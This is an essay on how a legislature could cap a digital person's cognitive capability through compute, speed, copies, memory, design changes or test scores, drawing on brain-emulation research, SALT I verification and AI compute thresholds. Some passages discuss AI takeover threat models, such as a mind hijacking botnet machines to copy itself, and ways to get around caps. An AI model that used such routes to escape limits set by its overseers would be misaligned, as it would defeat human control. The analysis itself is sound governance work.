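# What a cap on a digital person's cognitive capability would actually limit

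## What a digital person is and what a cap would act on

A digital person is a mind that runs as software on computers and has the standing of a person. None exists yet. Writers most often discuss emulations, which engineers would make by copying the structure and workings of a particular brain. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, describes an emulation as a computer simulation of a specific person who lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox as the original would. Karnofsky's category also includes minds quite unlike ours that still count as descendants of humanity, so an artificial mind built from scratch could be a digital person too, if the law gave it that standing.

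A cap is a legal upper limit on some quantity belonging to a digital person. Speed limits on roads work because a roadside device can measure speed, but cognitive capability has no comparable measure. A legislature that wants to limit a digital person's capability has to choose something measurable to stand in for it, and what the law prevents will depend on that choice.

### How far brain emulation has got

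*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separates emulation from simulation, following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any method, but an emulation must match them by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report uses "whole brain" only for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

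To build a digital person, researchers record activity in the living brain, then fix, slice and image the dead brain to get its wiring diagram (the connectome), and turn both into a model that runs. All three steps are incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once; the best efforts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

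The fruit fly is the best example of what a wiring diagram can and cannot do. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned each of the 172,433 neurons in a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Without any training, the network steered a simulated body around walls to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. It reached 18% when they shuffled which neuron connects to which, while keeping each neuron's number and type of connections, so the behaviour depends on the specific wiring. But any odour set off 68% of the cells in the fly's learning centre, against 5 to 10% in a live fly, until the team turned one class of synapses down to 15% of its strength. And the escape signal did not reach the take-off muscle's neuron until they added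 an electrical connection by hand, because the connectome does not record electrical connections.

*FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of about 166,700 neurons on a single chip, so hardware is not the obstacle to uploading a fly. When videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online in September 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues propose to learn these values from tissue that researchers have both imaged in molecular detail and tested electrically, but the paired datasets this would need do not exist yet.

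Some much larger projects sound closer to a human emulation than they are. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the human count, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They drew the wiring statistically from brain scans, so the model doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. They also kept every synapse fixed. Their software can regenerate connections from a random-number generator instead of storing them, which works only because nothing in the model learns. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is even further from an emulation. It will be an AI model, which the team intends to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) forecasts a coarse-grained twin of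 the mouse within five years.

### What changes when a mind is software

Software minds would differ from biological ones in a few ways that matter to a lawmaker. Anyone with access to a software mind's file could copy it. Minnick and colleagues did this on a small scale, running twenty simulated flies, each with its own starting conditions, from the map of a single dead fly. An operator could also speed a mind up or slow it down. Subjective speed means seconds of experienced thinking per second of clock time, so a biological human has speed 1. Karnofsky thinks digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster. An operator could also pause a person by setting the speed to 0, then resume years later or restart from an earlier saved state.

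Editing is the strangest of these. The fly team silenced types of neuron one at a time and rescaled whole classes of synapse. In an animal this would require surgery or genetic engineering, but in a program it only requires changing a number. Someone who could do this to a digital person could change the person's design, meaning the mind's structure and update rules rather than what it has learned.

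Digital people could also combine these abilities. Karnofsky imagines them copying themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem or a skill, keeping only the most successful version, and then copying that one many times. The group could get far more done than one human even if no copy started out cleverer than the original.

The case for a cap starts with the problems digital minds could cause. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that mass-produced minds that reliably support any cause would break one-person-one-vote democracy, and that cheap copying would strain any universal basic income. They raise the possibility that misaligned or criminal AIs might be highly dangerous during parts of the transition to machine intelligence. They also suggest that freedoms of thought, speech and reproduction may need adapting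 for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. But they propose a principle that weighs against a cap: two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. A cap on digital people alone would therefore need some justification beyond their hardware, though Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status does not always require equal treatment.

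### Six quantities and how they fit together

A legislature could write a cap in terms of any of these:

- Computing power, the arithmetic that hardware does to run the person. The law could limit the computing rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s), or the computing total, in operations over a whole run or period (FLOP).
- Memory, the amount of data that the person's mind can hold, whether in use or in storage.
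- Subjective speed, as defined above.
- Number of copies, where a copy is one separately running instance of a digital person.
- Changes to the design of the mind, measured from some starting point such as the original brain. Ordinary learning would not count.
- Scores on tests of ability, with a ceiling on how well the person may perform.

Simple arithmetic links computing rate, speed and copies:

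C = N × s × c

The computing rate C equals N × s × c, where N is the number of copies, s is their subjective speed, and c is the number of operations one mind needs per subjective second. Suppose a law caps C at 1,000 times what one mind needs at speed 1. That allows 1,000 copies at speed 1, 50 at speed 20, or one at speed 1,000. In each case the thinking rate, N × s, is 1,000. If the copies run at different speeds, C is the sum of s × c over all of them, and a paused copy adds nothing.

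The formula assumes that doubling a mind's speed exactly doubles its operations per second, which ignores the overhead of moving data around. It also treats c as known and fixed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, using models that treat the neuron as a single point or as five compartments. The level of detail alone therefore changes the estimate about thirteenfold, and estimates for the human brain range more widely still. If programmers find a way to run the same person with fewer operations, c falls, and the same limit on C then permits more copies or more speed.

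The formula has no term for how well the mind thinks. The shuffled fly network found less than a fifth as many odor sources as the intact one, even though it had the same number of neurons and connections and each step of the simulation should have taken roughly the same amount of computation. This shows that two minds can have about the same c and very different abilities, though a fly finding food is very different from a person planning something dangerous. A better design or a better education could also raise a person's ability without changing N, s or c.

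Limits on computing rate and on total computing restrict different things. The total is the rate multiplied by clock time. Since speed multiplied by clock time is subjective time, the total for one copy is c multiplied by the subjective seconds it has lived, regardless of speed. Ten subjective years require the same number of operations whether they take ten calendar years or one. A lifetime limit on the total would therefore limit lifespan, because once the person had used it up, someone would have to switch them off. A yearly limit avoids that but allows bursts. A person with a yearly allowance for speed 1 could use all of it in one hour at speed 8,760 and stay paused for the rest of the year.

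### Person, machine or owner

A cap also has to apply to some particular thing. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) finds it hard even to count digital minds, because they need not stay on particular hardware and operators can transmit, clone or fork them. Shiller notes that one AI model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends.

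If the law caps each machine, a person who runs on ten machines gets ten times the allowance, while ten people who share one machine get a tenth each. If it caps each hardware owner, a company that hosts a million people has the same limit as someone who hosts only themselves, and each hosted person's allowance depends on how many others share the company's servers. A cap on each person seems fairer, but the law would have to define who counts as the same person once copies exist. If every copy is a new person with its own allowance, the cap doesn't limit the number of copies. If all copies share one allowance, making a second copy halves what the first can use.

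Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might hold rights and responsibilities collectively, just as we hold a person responsible today for what they did years ago. They also argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. These two ideas are compatible, because a law could set the limit per person and measure it on the hardware.

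### What the evidence can come from

No digital person exists to study, so comparisons of these caps have to rely on indirect evidence. Estimates of computing and memory needs come from brain-emulation research on small animals and simplified neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation would need. If the missing details take a lot of computation to simulate, c could be far higher than estimates from present models.

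Theory can show what a cap would permit if certain premises hold, but some of those premises are stronger than others. The formula for C is true by definition once its terms are fixed. The claim that subjective time is proportional to speed of computation is a philosophical position, one of many that Bostrom and Shulman put forward "very tentatively".

Human cognition is the only evidence about actual persons, and it covers a narrow range. Everyone psychologists have tested existed as a single copy, ran at speed 1, and had a brain of roughly the usual size, so any conclusion about a person at speed 100 is an extrapolation.

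Present AI systems fill part of that gap, because people already copy them and give them more computing power, and can measure the results. But they are not emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Training on more text does not by itself remove the problem, since text holds far less information than the brain that produced it. Shiller's forecast of hundreds of millions of "digital minds" by the early 2030s also concerns AI systems that show traits such as stable goals and personality, not emulations. Findings from AI probably apply best to emulations when they depend only on a mind being software, such as the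 effects of running many copies at once, and less well when they depend on how the system learned, such as how much ability a given amount of training computation produces.

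## Deciding which danger the cap should prevent and how to test a quantity

A legislature can't choose sensibly among the six quantities until it has decided which danger the cap should prevent. Dangerous capability means the ability to cause catastrophic harm, to seize control, or to give others the means to do either, and these require different things of a mind. A mind would have to be fast to take over a power grid before its operators notice, get through an enormous amount of work to dominate an economy, and be very clever to invent a weapon that nobody else has thought of. Giving others the means may require no unusual ability, since a digital copy of an ordinary weapons expert, running alone at speed 1, could publish what the expert knows.

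### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms he describes of minds that far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when more are added or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than us at what we already do.

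Three of the six quantities match these forms fairly well: subjective speed, number of copies, and changes to design. Computing power covers both speed and number of copies, since it limits the thinking rate. Memory could contribute to any of the forms. Test scores measure the result, whatever produced it.

Bostrom also argues that the three forms differ in "direct reach", because each suits different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A very fast researcher or a very large team could work out how to design a better mind. If that is right, a cap on one form gains time but does not rule out the other two. How much time depends on how hard minds are to improve, which nobody knows.

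Speed is a better substitute for numbers than numbers are for speed. In the reading guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. A group needs work that it can split up, and it loses time to communication. According to the guide, a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can, at least as well, with a possible exception where the group's members know different things. So a cap on copies with no limit on speed probably allows more capability than a cap on speed with no limit on copies.

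### Matching digital advantages to quantities

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) divides the possible advantages of digital minds over humans more finely, into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Sotala does not discuss caps, so the second and third columns here are inferences from how each advantage works.

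| Advantage in Sotala's list | Quantity that limits it most directly | What that limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: faster serial thinking | Subjective speed | Better use of the same subjective time |
| Hardware: more parallel processing | Computing rate | More efficient code |
| Hardware: more memory | Memory | Notes and databases outside the mind |
| Self-improvement: better algorithms | Changes to design | Faster code for an unchanged mind |
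| Self-improvement: new mental modules | Changes to design | Separate software tools |
| Self-improvement: no boredom or fatigue | Changes to design | Restarting from a rested saved state |
| Cooperation: copying | Number of copies | Speeding up the permitted copies |
| Cooperation: near-perfect teamwork | Number of copies, indirectly | Close teamwork between different people |
| Cooperation: faster, clearer communication | None | Almost everything short of redesign |
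| Cooperation: sharing skills as modules | Changes to design, if the law counts imported skills | Ordinary teaching |
| Fewer biases in reasoning | Changes to design | Training and checklists |

Changes to design appear most often, but design is much harder to quantify than speed or number of copies. Test scores are not in the second column because a ceiling on scores would in principle limit all of these advantages at once, provided the test brings out the ability.

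The entry on fatigue shows how easily an advantage can escape all the caps. Sotala takes from Shulman the idea of saving an emulation while it is rested and motivated, running it until it tires, then deleting it and restarting from the saved version. Only one copy runs at a time, its speed stays at 1 and its design never changes, so caps on all three quantities would still permit a worker who is always fresh. A legislature that objected to this, perhaps because each round ends with a deletion, would have to regulate saved states directly.

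### When a capable person is dangerous

Sotala distinguishes intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, from "optimization power", an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals. Optimization power also depends on allies and resources, so two people with the same mind can differ a lot in how much harm they could do.

Sotala's estimate of how far a digital mind could copy itself by hacking illustrates this. The estimate assumes that the mind can hijack about as many computers as the largest criminal networks of the time, which one study put at 350,000 machines, and that each machine is a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of 2012. If a mind needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, those machines could run 12,000 copies. But Sotala also cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that an emulation needs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s to run in real time. Even at the bottom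 of that range, the same machines would supply only about an eighth of what one emulation needs. The number of copies a mind can make with the same hacking skill therefore depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs.

Causing harm takes ability, but also access, resources and intent, which none of the six quantities measures. A person at speed 1 who controls a dam's floodgates could do more damage than a person at speed 50 who proves theorems on an isolated server. Existing law partly controls this risk in humans by restricting access, for example through licences for explosives and dangerous pathogens, and similar rules could apply to digital people. Intent is harder to regulate because it is part of a person's mental content, which outside verifiers cannot read. Before capping anyone's mind, a drafter should check whether restricting access would prevent the same harm while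 burdening the person less.

John Danaher, a philosopher who writes on law and technology, takes a related worry further in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, on Sotala's paper. Danaher calls the claim that future AIs could have decisive advantages over humans the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". The usual argument for catastrophe needs both this thesis and hostile goals, because a hostile AI with merely human means would be no more worrying than hostile humans. Danaher thinks Sotala makes a reasonably powerful case for the thesis, but objects that the advantages must also be of the right kind and that the steps from, say, better teamwork to disaster remain sketchy. Some kinds of thinking may not split into parallel parts, and self-interest may be useful to any very intelligent machine, which would prevent perfect cooperation. If Danaher is right, showing that fast minds have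 an advantage is not enough to justify a cap on speed.

Sotala's paper contains most of a reply. One argument is that small advantages accumulate, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month each year. This is weak on its own, because someone who works 44 hours a week instead of 40 has the same advantage and isn't considered a threat. Copies that cooperate are more worrying, because they could pool their earnings and control a large share of the world's wealth. The strongest argument is that rough equality between humans and digital minds might not last. Rival groups could keep each other in check for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software upset the balance. Physical limits leave plenty of room for such a breakthrough. Sotala cites a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter, which is 10¹⁵ times the highest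 figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

A catastrophe also doesn't require an advantage over all of humanity, since someone could cause one by giving a terrorist group a working weapon. Danaher's objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for a cap. But it counts against very tight caps, because a limit at speed 1.1 would restrict a great many people to prevent an advantage that probably wouldn't lead to a catastrophe.

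### Five questions to ask of any quantity

1. If the law holds the quantity fixed, how far can dangerous capability still rise?
2. If the quantity rises past the limit, how many of the people above it are harmless?
3. Will the same limit permit the same things in ten years?
4. Can a person gain the same ability by using more of something else?
5. What would an inspector have to see?

Holding a quantity fixed tests the worst case, because a single catastrophe is enough. Humans already give a partial answer for several quantities at once, since a few of them have designed nuclear weapons without copies, extra speed or unusually large brains. No cap at or above the human level can bring the danger to zero, so the useful comparison is with the level of danger that societies already live with.

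The question about harmless people concerns tracking in the other direction, and the answer depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Suppose that one in a thousand of a million uncapped digital people is dangerous, and that a proposed limit separates the two groups well, so that 90% of the dangerous people exceed it but only 5% of the harmless ones do. Then 900 dangerous people are over the limit, along with 49,950 harmless ones. About 98% of the people whom the cap would restrain pose no danger, and 100 dangerous people remain under it. These numbers are invented, but any cap aimed at a rare danger will have this problem unless the quantity tracks the danger very closely.

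Computing power shows one way in which harmless people could end up over a limit. Amdahl's law, which Sotala uses, gives the speed-up from running a program on n processors when a fraction f of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If f is 0.95 and n is 1,000, the speed-up is just under 20, so a person with a thousand times the usual computing power might think only twenty times as fast. Sotala notes that people often use extra processors to work on a larger problem in the same time, and that for a mind they might act like a bigger working memory. But an inspector could not tell from the computing rate alone whether the emulation was thinking faster, had something like a bigger working memory, or was running on inefficient code.

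Some limits can also loosen over time, because better algorithms do more with the same computing rate. Sotala cites a report by US presidential advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A limit on computing rate set in 1988 would have blocked the hardware gain but none of the algorithmic gain. This is one striking benchmark, and emulations may improve less, since they can't take just any shortcut to the answer. A limit on subjective speed would not loosen in this way, because speed 10 means the same thing in any year.

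A person can compensate for a capped quantity with another of the six quantities or with something outside the mind. If the law caps only copies, a person can speed up the permitted ones. If the law forbids a new mental module for arithmetic, the person can use a calculator. Some substitutes are poor, as with the ten people looking up one fact, so the drafter needs to know what resources the substitute requires and how much of the ability it recovers.

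The last question rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study of nuclear arms control for the US Congress, explains that specialists avoid the word "verifiability" because it suggests an unattainable certainty. They ask instead whether verification is adequate, and answer with a level of confidence from very low to high. Lowenthal also points out that stricter limits make cheating more effective, because when each side has fewer weapons, fewer hidden ones are enough to upset the balance. Likewise, one hidden copy adds 50% to a permitted two but only 0.05% to a permitted 2,000, so a strict cap needs better inspection than a loose one.

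### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The easiest quantity to count is sometimes not very close to the danger. One example is SALT I, the Interim Agreement on nuclear missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. According to NTI's *SALT I Interim Agreement*, neither country could start building new fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles after 1 July 1972, and the United States could have at most 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union 950. Both could modernise the missiles inside. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries could fit a missile with several warheads aimed at different targets.

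According to Lowenthal, the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. Satellites could photograph launchers, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) confirms that satellites verified compliance without inspectors on the ground. Once a missile is in its silo, however, the only sure way to count its warheads is to inspect it in person.

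Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, give counts for the end of each year. Adding their figures for land-based and submarine missiles, and leaving out bombers, gives these totals:

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
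| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

Over the agreement's intended five years, American warheads rose by 73% with no additional launchers. Soviet warheads rose by 83%, and by 1979 they had tripled. Soviet launchers rose by only about 17% by 1977, and the increase was entirely on submarines, where the agreement allowed more.

Other counts also show increases, though their totals differ. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts about 5,000 American missile warheads in 1972 and 7,700 in 1977. The US Defense Department's published totals, which include bomber weapons, are lower than Norris and Cochran's. They rise from 5,700 to 8,400 for the United States and from 2,500 to 3,300 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet figures are less certain because Norris and Cochran assumed that each multiple-warhead missile carried either its maximum load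 or the number of warheads the treaties attributed to it, and they doubt that every missile did.

The increase began before the agreement. The American total more than doubled between the end of 1970 and the end of 1972, and FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* describes a vigorous American programme to fit multiple warheads during the talks. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes the later Soviet build-up to the same technology. The launcher limit did not stop this change because it left both sides free to make it.

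Michael Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the negotiators could have verified a better limit than the one they accepted. Nobody could count warheads in a silo from space, but each side could observe the other's flight tests, so he thinks a ban on testing multiple warheads could have been monitored without inspections on the ground. An official advisory committee told the Nixon administration the same thing. In Krepon's account, the main obstacle was that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapons. A drafter who is told that a quantity is impossible to verify therefore has reason to ask whether some earlier, visible step is easier to check, and whether the person saying so opposes the limit itself.

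The next treaty, SALT II, used flight tests differently, counting certain missiles as carrying the most warheads anyone had seen them tested with. This closed the gap without inspections, but it overcounted. Lowenthal calculates that the 550 American Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads each, 1,650 in all, but a strict version of the rule would count 3,850 because the missiles had flown with up to seven. Lowenthal adds that such a rule gives each side a reason to load every missile to the maximum, since it will count as full anyway.

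A law on digital people could copy this approach by treating every computer as if it ran as many copies as it could hold. An inspector would then need to check only the hardware. But if people kept spare capacity for backups or busy periods, copies that did not exist would count against their allowance, which would give them a reason to create those copies.

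## Limiting computing power

A legislature could cap computing power as a rate or as a total over some period. A rate limit might bar a person from running on more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at any moment. A limit on the total might allow 8.64 × 10²² FLOP in any 24 hours, which averages to the same rate. Suppose that either limit applies per person, so all of a person's copies share it.

A rate limit on computing prevents bursts, so it suits dangers that depend on speed, such as an attack on a power grid. A limit on total computing allows bursts but restricts how much work the digital person can do, which matters more if the worry is economic dominance. A rate limit also caps the total at the rate multiplied by the time, so a separate limit on the total only makes a difference if it is lower than that.

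A shorter period allows only smaller bursts, since a person whose hourly allowance is enough to run at speed 1 can save up at most an hour of thought. The period should roll forward continuously, because with fixed calendar days a person could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

The law also has to define which operations count. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes a basic human-scale brain model that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real time, because the connections between the chips were too slow. If the law counted the operations the hardware could perform, a digital person running on a similar system would use up their allowance on chips that were idle much of the time. Inspectors would need records from inside the machine to count only the operations performed. The law would also have to specify numerical precision,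 since chips do many more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones.

A cap is harder to apply to work that the person hands to other software. A digital person at the limit could ask an ordinary AI system on another computer to do part of their thinking. If legislators don't count this work toward the cap, the cap is easy to get around. If they do, they need to explain why biological humans may use as much AI as they can afford.

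### What one human mind would need

Estimates of c, the operations one mind needs per subjective second, vary by many orders of magnitude. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 brain emulation roadmap gives 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on how much biological detail matters. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels of detail that the roadmap's workshop participants thought most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the cells' detailed electrical behaviour 10²², and a model that includes their chemistry 10²⁵.

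Zanichelli and colleagues work out two scenarios of their own. In the simpler one, each neuron is a leaky store of charge that fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Simulating a neuron this way takes only 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The more complex scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the ion channels in each, and includes synapses that become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of the same work (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives a single figure of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human-sized brain.

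Both scenarios leave out the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation based on either one could not form new memories. They also leave out neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once) and the brain's non-neuronal cells. A digital person who could learn and had moods would probably need more computation than either scenario includes, but nobody knows how much more.

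Better programming could lower the figure again. A standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second. Recordings from human cortex often show average firing rates of only 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, so most synapse updates accomplish little. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, because synapses account for most of it. The saving shrinks in dense networks with many spikes, where tracking the events requires much more computation.

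All of these figures are for reproducing how a brain works. Other researchers give lower estimates for the computation needed to match what a brain can do. Shiller adopts 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure Joe Carlsmith preferred in a 2020 survey of the proposals. AI Impacts cites Eric Drexler's argument, based on comparing AI systems with brains on the same narrow tasks, that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. AI Impacts also derives an estimate of roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from how fast brains and supercomputers pass messages around a network. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a deliberately rough yardstick, since there is no canonical answer to how much computation a brain does.

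Estimates for emulations are plausibly higher because an emulation has to calculate how cells behave, while the cells in a brain simply follow physics. Much of that behaviour may contribute nothing to thinking, and an artificial person built from scratch could leave that part out. So a digital person of human ability might need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if engineers designed the mind and 10²² FLOP/s if they copied a brain.

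### What a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would permit

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s at speed 1 | What the limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, matching the brain's competence | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 copies at speed 1 |
| 2008 roadmap, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | One copy at speed 1 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, online summary | 10¹⁹ | One copy at speed 0.1 |
| 2008 roadmap, detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | One copy at speed 0.0001 |
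| 2008 roadmap, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | One copy at speed 0.0000001 |

In the fourth row, one subjective day takes 27 years. In the last, one subjective second takes about four months. The same legal cap could therefore allow everyone a private workforce of a thousand or effectively prevent emulations from taking part in society. A legislature that writes 10¹⁸ into law will have little idea which of these it is choosing until somebody has built an emulation and measured it.

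Software could also move a person from one row to another. Suppose an emulation needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and event-driven code cuts that by a factor of 100. Under the same limit, the person goes from speed 0.1 to speed 10 without learning anything new, buying hardware or changing their design.

A fixed number also treats people with the same abilities differently if they need different amounts of computing power. If one needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the other 10²², the limit lets the first run a thousand copies and nearly stops the second, although the second is no more dangerous at speed 1. This conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that minds with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status.

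One solution is to set each person's limit at a multiple of the computing power they need to run one copy at speed 1. With a multiple of 10, everyone could run ten copies at speed 1, or one at speed 10. But the law would then be limiting the thinking rate and using computing power only to measure it. Someone could also easily cheat by registering while running on wasteful code that needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, then switching to efficient code that needs 10¹⁷, which would give them a hundred times the intended allowance. Regulators would have to repeat the measurement whenever the code changed.

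### Thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws already include computing thresholds. Most apply to the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶. Both thresholds trigger extra duties for the developer but do not ban anything.

Several proposed treaties would go further. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the numbers in four of them, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Three of these also restrict chip clusters by computing rate or number of chips.

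| Rule | Training total (FLOP) | Cluster of chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10²⁵ | No limit |
| California SB 53 | Extra duties above 10²⁶ | No limit |
| Al Ramiah proposal | Ban above 10²⁵ | No limit |
| Scher proposal | Monitoring above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti proposal | Licence above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
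| Aguirre proposal | Licence above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

The cluster limits are the closest existing model for a cap on digital people, because they restrict how much computation hardware can do per second, whatever it is running. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so by Carlsmith's estimate, sixteen of them could run sixteen people. If each person instead requires 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, Miotti's ban would allow one emulation per cluster at speed 1, and Aguirre's would allow ten.

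Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using training compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start training, and outsiders can check it without testing the model. Ord (2025) summarises their argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writing that a threshold lets regulators single out the few systems that could be dangerous and leave the great majority alone. The threshold doesn't have to be very accurate, because regulators can look more closely at whatever exceeds it.

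Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has argued against relying on these thresholds because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. There is good evidence for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120B. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025 but fell below the EU's threshold.

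Hooker's objection is stronger against a cap on people than against a filter for AI models. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas a harmless person caught by a cap has to think more slowly or give up a copy. A measure accurate enough to decide who gets an inspection may therefore be too inaccurate to decide how much someone may think.

Digital people also differ from AI models in having no training run to restrict, since an emulation's abilities come from the scanned person's life. Training thresholds work, as far as they do, because training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and concludes that restricting training is much easier than restricting use. A cap on digital people would have to restrict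 running them, which is harder. The difficulty again depends on c, since one person would fill a large data centre at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s but fit on a single chip at 10¹⁵.

### Trading training for computing at the time of use

Ord describes another way for a model below a training threshold to become as capable as one above it, which is to spend more computation each time someone uses it. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. It did better on a hard mathematics benchmark the more computation it used on each problem. Ord cites studies which found that ten times as much computation at the time of use often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. From these he takes a rule of thumb:

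effective training (powers of ten) = actual training + 0.7 × increase in use

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is a hundred times the EU's threshold.

This exchange has limits, because many techniques eventually stop benefiting from more computation, although Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and some mathematics, and on tasks that take humans a long time. More computation might help a digital person a lot in planning a complicated crime, because such planning takes humans a long time, but the plan would be harder to check than a program.

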